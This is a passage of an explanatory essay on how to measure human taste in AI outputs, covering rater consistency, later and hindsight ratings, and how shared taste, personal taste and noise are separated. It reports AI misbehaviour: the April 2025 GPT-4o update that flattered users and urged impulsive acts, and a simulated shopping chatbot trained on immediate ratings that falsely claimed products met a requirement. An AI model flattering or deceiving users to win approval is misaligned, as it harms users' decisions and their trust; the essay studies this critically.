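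Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the final labels in PluriHarms. When they left out the less consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Their measure of consistency doesn't use repeats either. It divides the variation in a rater's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. Someone who separates mild requests about self-harm from serious ones therefore counts as less consistent than someone who scores them all at 90. Filtering on this measure may remove some discerning raters along with the erratic ones.

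The more consistent raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so leaving out the less consistent raters makes the labels stricter. Stricter labels aren't necessarily better, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Demographic and psychological traits predicted very little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it with a questionnaire about those traits.

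### How the task affects consistency

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) includes a small check of how closely raters agreed with their own earlier judgements. Representatives of three disability communities rated AI-generated pictures of people like themselves on a five-point scale, and one community supplied extra ratings for the check. The researchers found some randomness but describe the judgements as reasonably coherent. They had decided against pairwise comparisons because the representatives found it hard to compare pictures with different flaws. Prolific is also planning a repeat study for HUMAINE.

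Tasks with fixed rules can produce almost perfect consistency. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents. When the same phrase came up again weeks or months later, the expert gave it the same labels 99–100% of the time. The phrases were formulaic, which makes consistency easy, but the result shows that people can be consistent when they repeat a task.

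A single judgement can also have a stable part and an unstable one. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story. The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The expert's self-agreement (kappa) was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had invented them. Similarly, raters of AI outputs might agree with themselves on which reply is more accurate but waver on which is better written, and a form with one overall question would not show this difference.

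### Changed answers and changed rules

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a far larger repeat test. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants, drinking habits and past violent crimes. These are moral choices about invented patients, so the figures don't measure how often people change their minds about AI outputs, but the same design could be used to study that.

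Participants took part in up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart, with 60 comparisons in each. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the sides and the order of the features each time. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, so each person answered each repeated comparison six to ten times. That is enough to begin separating stable taste from momentary preference.

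On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Two answers from the same person differ more often than this. If everyone departed from their usual answer 20% of the time, two answers from the same person would differ 32% of the time, a repeat agreement of 68%. The measure also makes people who guess look more consistent than they are. Someone who flips a coin ten times will depart from their "usual" answer only about 38% of the time, because the usual answer is whichever came up more often.

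People changed their answers more often on difficult comparisons. To measure difficulty, Keswani and colleagues used each person's other answers to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then calculated how close the two patients' scores were. They take the link between difficulty and changed answers as evidence that the changes are more than random noise. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same link for someone whose weights never change, because the choice is nearly random when the scores are close. The finding does suggest that people mostly change their answers when they have little reason to prefer one option.

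The most useful part of the study is its attempt to separate changed answers from changed rules. For each session, the researchers fitted a model that predicted a person's choices from the patients' features. They then had the models from different sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. If the predictions mostly agreed, the person was probably still weighing the features in the same way. Dividing the participants at the median on each measure gave four groups:

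| | Rule more stable | Rule less stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers more stable** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Answers less stable** | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people with a stable rule and unstable answers look like raters with a lasting preference and a lot of noise. They tended to weigh many features, which may have left them with more close calls. The 49 with stable answers and an unstable rule are more worrying for anyone who relies on repeats, because their answers to the six repeated comparisons gave little sign that their rule was shifting. Over time, they relied on fewer features. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about, and Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which.

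Some of the 153 people who were unstable on both measures may not have changed their rule at all. Each model is an estimate from 60 answers, so if the answers are noisy, the estimated weights will move from session to session even when the person's real rule stays the same. Modest evidence suggests that some participants did change their rule. The models were slightly less similar the further apart the sessions were, with a rank correlation of −0.12, and random noise alone would not produce a trend over time.

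Instability also made choices harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's own choices, and the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 than for the 147 who were stable on both measures. For the 153, the error rate also grew with distance from the training data in three of four tests. An AI system tailored to these people would need new ratings from time to time.

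### Pictures and remembered answers

Research on art provides evidence closer to taste. Belchev and colleagues used pairs of abstract paintings that had split earlier students about evenly, so shared taste didn't favor either painting much. New students chose the more beautiful painting in each pair and, after six other comparisons, saw the pair again with the sides swapped. About 10% of them reversed their choice when the comparisons in between involved other paintings.

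That is high agreement for evenly matched paintings, but some of it may come from memory. Students who later identified their first choice correctly had reversed it 6% of the time, while those who got it wrong had reversed it 69% of the time. This link is strong, but it can't show whether memory causes consistency or the reverse, because the researchers tested memory only after the second choice. A student who switched paintings and then recalled only the latest choice would count as having misremembered the first.

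The experiment also showed that the comparisons in between can affect the repeated choice. In blocks where the researchers paired the student's first choice with more beautiful paintings and the rejected one with uglier paintings, reversals rose to between 14% and 17%, depending on the analysis. A rater who has just read several excellent poems may judge one they liked an hour ago more harshly, so researchers should vary what comes before a repeat.

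With longer gaps, agreement is lower but still well above chance. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, had 76 people aged 3 to 99 rank sets of eight pictures twice, two weeks apart. Even undergraduates, the most consistent group, moved each picture by about one place on average, compared with about 2.6 places for random rankings.

Undergraduates and older adults under retirement age still recognised about 95% of the pictures after two weeks, although recognising a landscape is much easier than remembering that one ranked it fifth. Pugach and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which people with Alzheimer's disease remembered the pictures much less well than healthy people of the same age, yet their preferences were about as stable. This is better evidence that consistency doesn't depend on remembering one's answers,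 though studies with small groups could easily miss a moderate effect.

People differ greatly in how consistent they are, so a group average can misrepresent an individual. *Beautiful secrets* (2022) reviews studies in which people rated the same images twice. Average correlations between the two rounds were around 0.7, where 1 means the ratings rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated. In another study, which showed images for only half a second, the median person had a correlation of 0.60, but individuals ranged from −0.09 to 0.90.

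It is unclear how well people remember their choices between AI replies. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between two replies and then justify the choice on a new page. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants did not notice the swap in 91% of these cases. If people can lose track of a choice within moments, they seem unlikely to recall it three days later. But some participants who did not object wrote justifications that fitted their original choice, so they had apparently retained some memory of it.

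Wu also cites experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces affected what they chose later. Belchev and colleagues mention similar research in which choosing an item made people like it more. A first vote can therefore influence the second even when the rater has forgotten it. This breaks the assumption behind p² + (1 − p)², and repeat agreement will usually overstate how strong the preference was before the first vote.

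### Changes of mind and steady biases

A rater who permanently changes their mind will fail a repeat test just as a guesser does. Several repeats can help tell the two apart, provided the researcher records the order of the answers. Someone who answers A, A, A, A, B, B, B, B has probably changed their mind, while A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B looks more like noise.

Researchers can also compare agreement after different waiting times. Agreement may be higher within a session than between sessions just because the rater's mood stays the same within a session. Comparing a gap of a few days with one of several months is a better check, since moods will have changed in both cases. Converse made a similar comparison between two years and four. Even when a change is real, the votes don't show whether the earlier or later vote deserves more trust. Asking after the rater has seen the consequences of using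 an output may help researchers decide.

Steady biases are a more serious problem because repeating a comparison doesn't reveal them. A rater who always picks the longer reply will have 100% repeat agreement, even if the replies swap sides. Differences in substance also raise repeat agreement. If one of two replies gets a sum wrong, most careful raters will reject it both times, so a dataset full of such pairs will have excellent repeat agreement but contain almost no information about taste.

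Low agreement can mislead too. Someone with a firm preference for dry prose may answer almost at random when both replies are dry, because neither suits that preference better. Their repeat agreement would be close to 50%, even though their taste hadn't changed.

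## Asking again after people have lived with the output

A rater can make the same choice all afternoon and still choose differently after a month of using the output. Suppose a woman asks two AI models how to handle a quarrel with her sister. One reply says she was right and drafts a stern message, while the other suggests a phone call. She reads both carefully and picks the first. But she hasn't sent the message yet, so she doesn't know how her sister will take it. She may also tire of the model's brisk manner, which is new to her, and the pleasure of being told she was right may fade.

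To collect a later rating, a researcher records a person's first choice, lets them use an output, and then asks the original question again, preferably showing both outputs so that the answer doesn't depend on memory. If the outputs are two drafts of a message, however, the person can send only one, so by the second rating they have used one draft and only read the other. Researchers who follow people for weeks therefore usually assign each person to one model at random and compare average ratings between groups. This shows how a model's ratings change with use, but not which model a particular person would prefer after using both.

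### The impulsive and the considered self

People's first choices are sometimes things they don't want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl may be making things worse. The same conclusion would probably be safe if the guest had emptied a bowl of salad.

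Their mathematical model describes someone scrolling through posts or videos on an online platform. The person has a considered self and an impulsive self. The considered self gets an average value *v* from each item, and after each item it remains interested with probability *q*. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could have been doing. With probability *p*, an item hooks the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one before the considered self can decide to leave. On average, a visit then has

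benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first fraction covers the items the considered self wanted. The second covers the items after the considered self wanted to stop, when the person stays only because the impulsive self keeps wanting more.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. If nothing tempts the impulsive self to continue, the average visit lasts five items and has a benefit of 5. The platform could lengthen it to nine items by offering content that stays interesting for longer (q = 8/9), which would raise the benefit to 9. Making the content more compulsive instead (p = 0.8) would also lengthen the visit to nine items, but the four extra items would be unwanted and the benefit would fall to 1. The platform would record the same average length either way. If *p* kept rising, the platform would see longer and longer visits until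 *p* passed 5/6, when the expected benefit would become negative and the considered self would abruptly stop visiting.

Compulsive content isn't always bad in this model, because it may also be more valuable. If *v* rose steadily from 2 to 4 as *p* went from 0 to 1, the benefit would climb from 5 to about 9.7 before falling to zero. Over the first part of that range, longer visits would mean happier users.

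Voting on two AI replies is different from scrolling, but people could still choose a flattering reply on impulse, just as they keep eating chips from a bowl in front of them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company running a platform sincerely wants to make its users happy, so the problem is how it interprets their behaviour. They suggest combining behavioural data with even small amounts of other data, which could include later ratings.

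### Rating with hindsight

People can also misjudge advice without being impulsive, because their first rating is partly a forecast. A shopper who has just chosen a television on a chatbot's recommendation rates the conversation by how good she expects the television to be, and the chatbot has influenced that expectation. Training on such ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for raising false hopes.

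Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose in *RLHS* that evaluators see the outcome before giving their rating. Waiting for real outcomes is slow and could harm people, so the researchers simulated the outcomes instead. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see, then buys one or none. The simulation then reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement. A judge compares two such episodes and picks the better one, and these choices train the chatbot. During training, an AI model played both the customer and the judge.

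The researchers scored actual benefit as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the customer bought a product that failed the requirement. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,200 would have been enough scored 0.8. In simulation, a small chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.71 for actual benefit. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. Training on hindsight ratings instead gave a lower satisfaction score, 0.41, but a higher actual benefit, +0.18.

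Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots trained in both ways on 200 people. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
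|---|---|---|
| First satisfaction rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second satisfaction rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely showed a difference that was obvious minutes later. But nobody took a television home, and the researchers had chosen what each person needed. The second rating mainly reflects whether the chatbot told the truth, which is a matter of substance, so it helps isolate taste only indirectly. Raters who know which advice worked have less reason to reward a confident manner as a sign of good advice.

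Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an early rating can miss. Suppose that the benefit from an output lies between 0 and 1 each week, and that the user values each week 10% less than the one before. After *n* weeks, the benefits still to come from two outputs can differ by at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ. This limit is 10 at the start, about 3.5 after ten weeks and 1.2 after twenty. One evening may be long enough to wait before asking again about a restaurant tip, but the wait for career advice could be years.

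Real users don't always notice when advice has gone wrong. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. An AI classifier flagged conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and these got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average where they had already acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

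This is only suggestive, because the analysis compares different conversations, not one user's earlier and later ratings. The classifier also often relied on expressions of regret to identify harmful actions, so the low ratings partly reflect how those conversations were selected. Still, acting on advice can't lead someone to correct a rating if they never find out that anything was wrong. Flattery may make finding out less likely. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments with 1,604 people in which flattering replies made participants less willing to repair a conflict. The woman who sent her sister the stern message might never learn that a phone call would have worked.

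### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

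The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

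Before the launch, a small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' positive reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day.

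In the first account, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" and to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. In the second, it promised to test for flattery before launches and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI didn't explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction, and the second list of changes doesn't include asking the same users again later.

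The episode fits the idea that people like flattery at first and tire of it later, but doesn't prove it. The few users who liked the update in testing and the people who objected after the launch may have been different people with different tastes. The expert testers also noticed something wrong without waiting weeks for the appeal to fade. OpenAI says their work involves "judgment and taste", which here meant discernment, and discernment can sometimes make a long wait unnecessary.

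### Ratings over several weeks

Better evidence on fading appeal comes from studies that follow the same people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make versions whose replies ranged from cold and formal to warm, personal and aimed at bonding with the user. Each participant used one version and rated it out of 100 after every conversation.

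In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the lead was only 4 points. Helpfulness ratings were about the same for both versions and stayed steady. A developer who asked only on the first day would have greatly overestimated how much more people would enjoy the warm manner a month later. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a similar decline in an earlier experiment, in which 118 people became less attracted to the chatbot Mitsuku over seven short conversations.

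Lost novelty probably explains only part of what Kirk and colleagues found. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. The cold versions were also new to participants, so if novelty had simply raised the ratings of every version at first, theirs should have fallen too. Some people seem to have come to like a manner they had disliked at first.

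The result also depends on what the researcher asks. Kirk and colleagues used sadness at the end of conversations as a sign of attachment, and it increased by about 2 points a week. In 23% of participants, attachment grew while liking fell. These participants might rate the model lower than they did a month earlier and still ask to keep it.

Flattery may keep its appeal for longer than warmth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. Throughout, people found the flattering version more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it. They also felt increasingly understood by it. Kirk and colleagues saw that feeling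 decline over four weeks, so the effect of repeated use evidently varies with the model or the conversations.

People who used the flattering version also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than those who used the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. The researchers treated this measure as exploratory, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Still, the finding shows why a later rating of the AI may not be enough, since asking people to rate it again after three weeks would have confirmed the first impression and missed this possible downside.

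Any study of repeated use also needs a comparison group. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI model on five consecutive days. Some of the models used earlier conversations or a questionnaire about the user, and others had no information about the user. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personalisation did. Without the impersonal version, the researchers could easily have attributed the effects of familiarity to personalisation.

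Use can also change what people want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed data from 981 people who had agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among people assigned to personal conversations, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, but it hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal topics. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the passing of a month can't explain that difference.

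These answers concern whom to talk to, not which of two outputs is better, and people may not act on them. Long studies also lose participants. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, and fewer than four in ten reached the final analysis. If people who disliked the conversations were more likely to drop out, the remaining group's answers would overstate ChatGPT's appeal.

### New information, fading novelty and changed taste

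People's preferences can change while their taste stays the same. In other experiments by Shi and colleagues, a five-minute conversation raised people's opinion of how supportive an AI could be, even among those who had wanted to talk to a human. They may have wanted the same kind of support as before and learned that an AI could provide it.

In the sum introduced earlier, new information corrects the rater's estimate of substance. Novelty is part of the passing state, although it may take weeks to fade. Only a change of taste alters the taste terms.

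Researchers can test whether new information explains a changed rating by giving new raters the facts at the start. If people who have just learned that a television lacks 8K rate the advice as harshly as disappointed buyers do, the information is enough to explain the lower rating. To test whether fading novelty explains the change, researchers can give people a break from the output, after which it may regain some of its appeal, or see whether an unfamiliar style gets a similar early boost. If a person's taste has changed, the change should last through the break and also appear in their ratings of outputs they have never seen.

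In an invented example, 70% of people choose chatty replies over dry ones at first. Among fresh raters who know how each reply worked out, 62% do. After a month of daily use, the share is 45%, and after another month without the AI it is back up to 57%. New information would explain 8 of the 25 points lost during the month of use, and fading novelty would explain the 12 regained during the break, leaving 5 for a change of taste. This assumes that the groups are comparable, that the effects add up and that tastes don't change during the break. Without the extra groups and the break, a researcher would see only the fall from 70% to 45%, and might call all of it a change of taste.

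### Whether the later verdict should count for more

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the considered self's preferences are the person's actual preferences. But someone who laughs at a silly poem on Monday and finds it embarrassing on Friday did enjoy it on Monday. Friday's judgment may come from a bad mood or a wish to seem sophisticated. In hindsight, people also fault sensible decisions that turned out badly by chance, such as a sound investment that lost money. And they may change their minds again later, like Hume's reader, whose favorite author went from Ovid to Horace to Tacitus.

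The objection is right that a rating doesn't deserve more weight just because it came later. But it doesn't undermine the main result of Kleinberg and colleagues, since even someone who sides with the impulsive self can't tell from the length of a visit what the considered self gained from it. A later rating can still deserve more weight, depending on why it changed.

If a buyer learns that the television she was advised to buy lacks a feature she needed, her later rating should count for more, because she would have wanted to know that from the start. If luck may have affected the rating, researchers can look at many people who followed the same advice, so that good and bad luck roughly cancel out. If the novelty has faded, the weight of the later rating should depend on how people will use the output. Guests hear a wedding toast once, so its first effect is what matters, but someone who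 reads an assistant's prose every day has good reason to care how it reads in the fourth week. If taste has changed, the newer rating usually predicts next month's choices better, though that doesn't mean the older taste was a mistake.

The hardest case is a taste that changed because of the AI. If a developer trained a model on preferences collected at the end of a month like the one Shi and colleagues studied, the model would be rewarded partly for satisfying preferences that the conversations had helped create. The developer could ask users whether they are glad their taste changed, but their answers could be shaped by the same change. Asking them at the start which changes they would welcome also takes their earlier preferences into account.

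## Comparing raters to separate shared taste, personal taste and noise

Asking one person to choose again after an hour or a month shows which of their choices last, but not whether other people would choose the same way. An editor who picks the dry summary every time may have an unusual taste for dry prose, or nearly everyone may prefer that summary. To find out, researchers have several people judge the same outputs.

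### The four parts of a rating

Psychologists who study beauty usually ask people to rate each item on a scale, and then divide every rating into parts:

rating = overall average + item effect + rater effect + rater-by-item effect + residual

The item effect is how far an item's average rating lies above or below the overall average, and psychologists treat it as shared taste. The rater effect, or severity, is how high or low a person's ratings are in general. The rater-by-item effect, or personal taste, is how much more or less a person consistently likes an item than those averages predict. The residual, or rater noise, is whatever doesn't recur. Researchers report how much each part varies as a share of the total variance.

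With AI outputs, the item effect includes not only shared taste but also the substance and surface features from the sum at the start, because a wrong answer lowers nearly everyone's rating and a compliment may raise it. Likewise, the rater-by-item effect combines personal taste with any lasting quirk, such as one person's habit of rewarding length.

The rater effect is ambiguous even for faces. Someone who gives every face a low rating may use the scale strictly or may find the faces less attractive. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, found that people who gave higher ratings also tended to look at the faces slightly longer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31, so some of the difference in ratings probably reflects real liking. The rater effect cancels out in a pairwise comparison.

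### Why the ratings must be repeated

Suppose three people rate three AI-designed cookbook covers out of 10, and again a week later. To keep the arithmetic simple, the averages are the same in both weeks.

| | Cover A | Cover B | Cover C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dora** | 10, then 10 | 7, then 8 | 4, then 3 | 7 |
| **Emil** | 6, then 7 | 7, then 6 | 5, then 5 | 6 |
| **Farah** | 8, then 7 | 4, then 4 | 3, then 4 | 5 |
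| **Average** | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Cover A scores 2 points above the overall average and Emil is neither strict nor generous, so the averages predict that he will give it an 8. In the first week he gives it a 6. The missing 2 points could be a lasting dislike or a bad moment, and nothing else in the first week's ratings can settle which. In the second week he gives it a 7, which is still 1 point short. Doing the same for every rating produces these leftovers:

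| | Cover A | Cover B | Cover C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dora** | +1, then +1 | 0, then +1 | −1, then −2 |
| **Emil** | −2, then −1 | +1, then 0 | +1, then +1 |
| **Farah** | +1, then 0 | −1, then −1 | 0, then +1 |

The squares of the first week's leftovers add up to 10, and so do those of the second week. Each total includes both personal taste and noise. Multiplying each first-week leftover by the matching second-week leftover and adding up the products gives 7. A lasting like or dislike has the same sign in both weeks, so it gives a positive product. Noise in one week is unrelated to noise in the next, so its products tend to cancel out. So about seven tenths of the leftover variance is personal taste and three tenths is noise.

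Dividing these totals by 4 gives the variances, because the rows and columns must sum to zero, which leaves only four of the nine leftovers free to vary. Personal taste then has a variance of 1.75 and noise 0.75. The covers' averages (8, 6 and 4) have a variance of 4, but this includes some personal taste and noise because each average comes from only three people. Subtracting that part, 0.71, leaves 3.29 for shared taste. The same correction leaves 0.29 for severity. Shared taste makes up 54% of the total, personal taste 29%, noise 12% and severity 5%. These estimates would be very rough with so few ratings, but the method is the same for a hundred raters.

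Emil also preferred cover B to cover A in the first week and A to B in the second. A repeated pairwise comparison would show only that his preference reversed, although both times he liked A less than the averages predicted.

With pairwise data, researchers can compare how often two people agree with each other and how often one person agrees with themselves. Agreement between people is hard to interpret without the second figure. In Hönekopp's example, different raters' scores correlate at only 0.40, but if each rater's own scores also correlate at 0.40 from one session to the next, all the lasting variation in their judgements is shared. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked correlated at 0.87 within raters and 0.79 between raters, so nearly all of the lasting variation was shared. For how dominant the faces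 looked, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, so personal standards may explain much more of the lasting variation.

Averaging over many raters can hide this difference. Psychologists often report Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how closely the average ratings from one group would match those from another group of the same size. Hönekopp points out that 80 raters whose scores correlate at only 0.10 would have an alpha of 0.90. Their averages are dependable because individual differences cancel out over 80 people. For the same reason, an AI leaderboard with thousands of votes can be stable even if its voters have little taste in common.

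### Faces, landscapes and paintings

Hönekopp had people rate photographs of faces twice, one week apart. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used the same method with 95 women, who rated 100 male faces and 100 abstract paintings. These are the shares of the total variance, with small session effects accounting for the rest.

| | Shared taste | Personal taste | Severity | Noise |
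|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White faces and raters** (Hönekopp) | 34.0% | 32.7% | 12.6% | 18.2% |
| **Ethnically mixed faces and raters** (Hönekopp) | 26.3% | 33.3% | 15.2% | 21.9% |
| **Faces** (Leder and colleagues) | 44.7% | 25.7% | 9.9% | 18.2% |
| **Abstract paintings** (Leder and colleagues) | 15.9% | 46.5% | 13.2% | 22.6% |

Noise was about the same for faces and paintings. People disagreed much more about the paintings, mostly because each person had lasting preferences of their own.

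The figures for Leder and colleagues come from the half of their participants they told to follow their own taste. They told the other half to rate as people in general would. For the paintings, the second instruction raised the shared part only from 15.9% to 17.9%, while noise rose from 22.6% to 31.1%. The participants apparently had little idea what others would like. Asking raters to judge AI-written poems on behalf of a typical user might likewise add guesswork without removing much personal taste.

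*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared more kinds of picture. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) reports that agreement between people was 66% for faces, 29% for natural landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art. People were about equally consistent with themselves in every category, so noise doesn't explain the drop. Participants also pressed keys rapidly to keep pictures they liked on the screen, and *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018) reports that agreement was again highest for faces, followed by landscapes. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to most people in similar ways, while people bring more varied experience to buildings and art. If they are right, AI-generated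 posters and poems should divide people more than realistic portraits.

People don't always agree most about faces. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalysed ratings from more than a thousand pairs of Australian twins. Personal taste and severity together made up 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. People therefore agreed more about scenes than about faces, the reverse of what Vessel and colleagues found, but they again agreed least about abstract images.

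The choice of items may explain some of this difference. When Hönekopp reanalysed only faces with middling average ratings, personal taste rose to 84% of lasting taste, leaving severity aside. Among the most and least attractive faces, it was 35%. The variance from personal taste was similar in both sets, at 0.64 and 0.68, but the variance from shared taste rose from 0.13 to 1.26 because the most and least attractive faces had larger differences that everyone could see. The percentage of taste that is shared therefore depends on the items being rated. A test of the four best AI models will tend to show less agreement than one that includes a bad model, even if the raters' tastes are the same.

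*Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that the shared part of judgments of faces was larger when people answered yes or no than when they used a scale with several points. Asking people to choose between two AI outputs could similarly make their tastes look more alike than asking for ratings would.

### Ten designers and four image models

Professional designers might agree more than the public about what looks good. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of ten designers' judgments of AI-generated graphics such as posters, logos and social media posts. All ten worked through Contra, a network for creative professionals, and had four to ten years of experience.

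The researchers divided the raters into two panels of five, and both panels judged overall preference. One panel received requests that described the style of the design, and also judged mood and tone, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typographic craft (choices such as font and spacing). The other received literal descriptions of the layout and contents, and also judged whether the colours and layout matched the description and whether the text was present and correctly spelled. Asking about each quality separately helps keep substance out of judgements of style.

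The researchers used 80 prompts for each of the nine criteria, and no prompt appeared under more than one criterion. Four image models (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) each produced one image per prompt, and the designers didn't know which model had made which. A designer saw two images at a time and clicked "I prefer left" or "I prefer right", and the researchers turned these choices into a ranking from first to fourth. The four images for each prompt form six pairs, so each criterion has 480 pairs with five votes on each.

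No designer's released choices contain a contradiction such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random between all six pairs would produce at least one such loop 62.5% of the time, so the designers were not guessing, unless the collection process removed the contradictions. But this only shows that they were consistent within a few minutes, because they did not judge the same pair again later.

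### Three measures of agreement

Kendall's tau compares two people's rankings of the same items. It is the number of pairs of items they put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one designer ranks four images A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 on average for random ones. Zhu and colleagues averaged it over the ten pairs of designers in a panel. An average tau of 0.15 means that two designers put a pair of images in the same order 57.5% of the time on average.

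The size of the majority is the share of the five designers who chose the winning image, which can be 60%, 80% or 100%.

A voting cycle occurs when a panel's majority preferences form a loop, even though each member's ranking is consistent. If three people rank three images, best first, as ABC, BCA and CAB, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. With five random rankings of four images per prompt, about 21% of prompts would contain a cycle, or 17 out of 80.

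| Criterion | Average tau | Two designers agree | Prompts with a cycle (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 0.224 | 61% | 5 |
| Spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 59% | 12 |
| Overall preference (description panel) | 0.163 | 58% | 12 |
| Overall preference (style panel) | 0.159 | 58% | 12 |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% | 10 |
| Colour accuracy | 0.144 | 57% | 9 |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% | 7 |
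| Typographic craft | 0.119 | 56% | 6 |
| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% | 11 |

The rankings were not random. For every criterion, the designers agreed far more often than chance would explain with this much data. But the agreement is weak, and one figure makes it look stronger than it is. Zhu and colleagues list 0.625 as the average majority that random raters would produce. When five people flip coins, they split 3–2 in 20 cases out of 32, 4–1 in 10 and 5–0 in 2, so the average majority is

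0.6 × 20/32 + 0.8 × 10/32 + 1.0 × 2/32 = 0.6875

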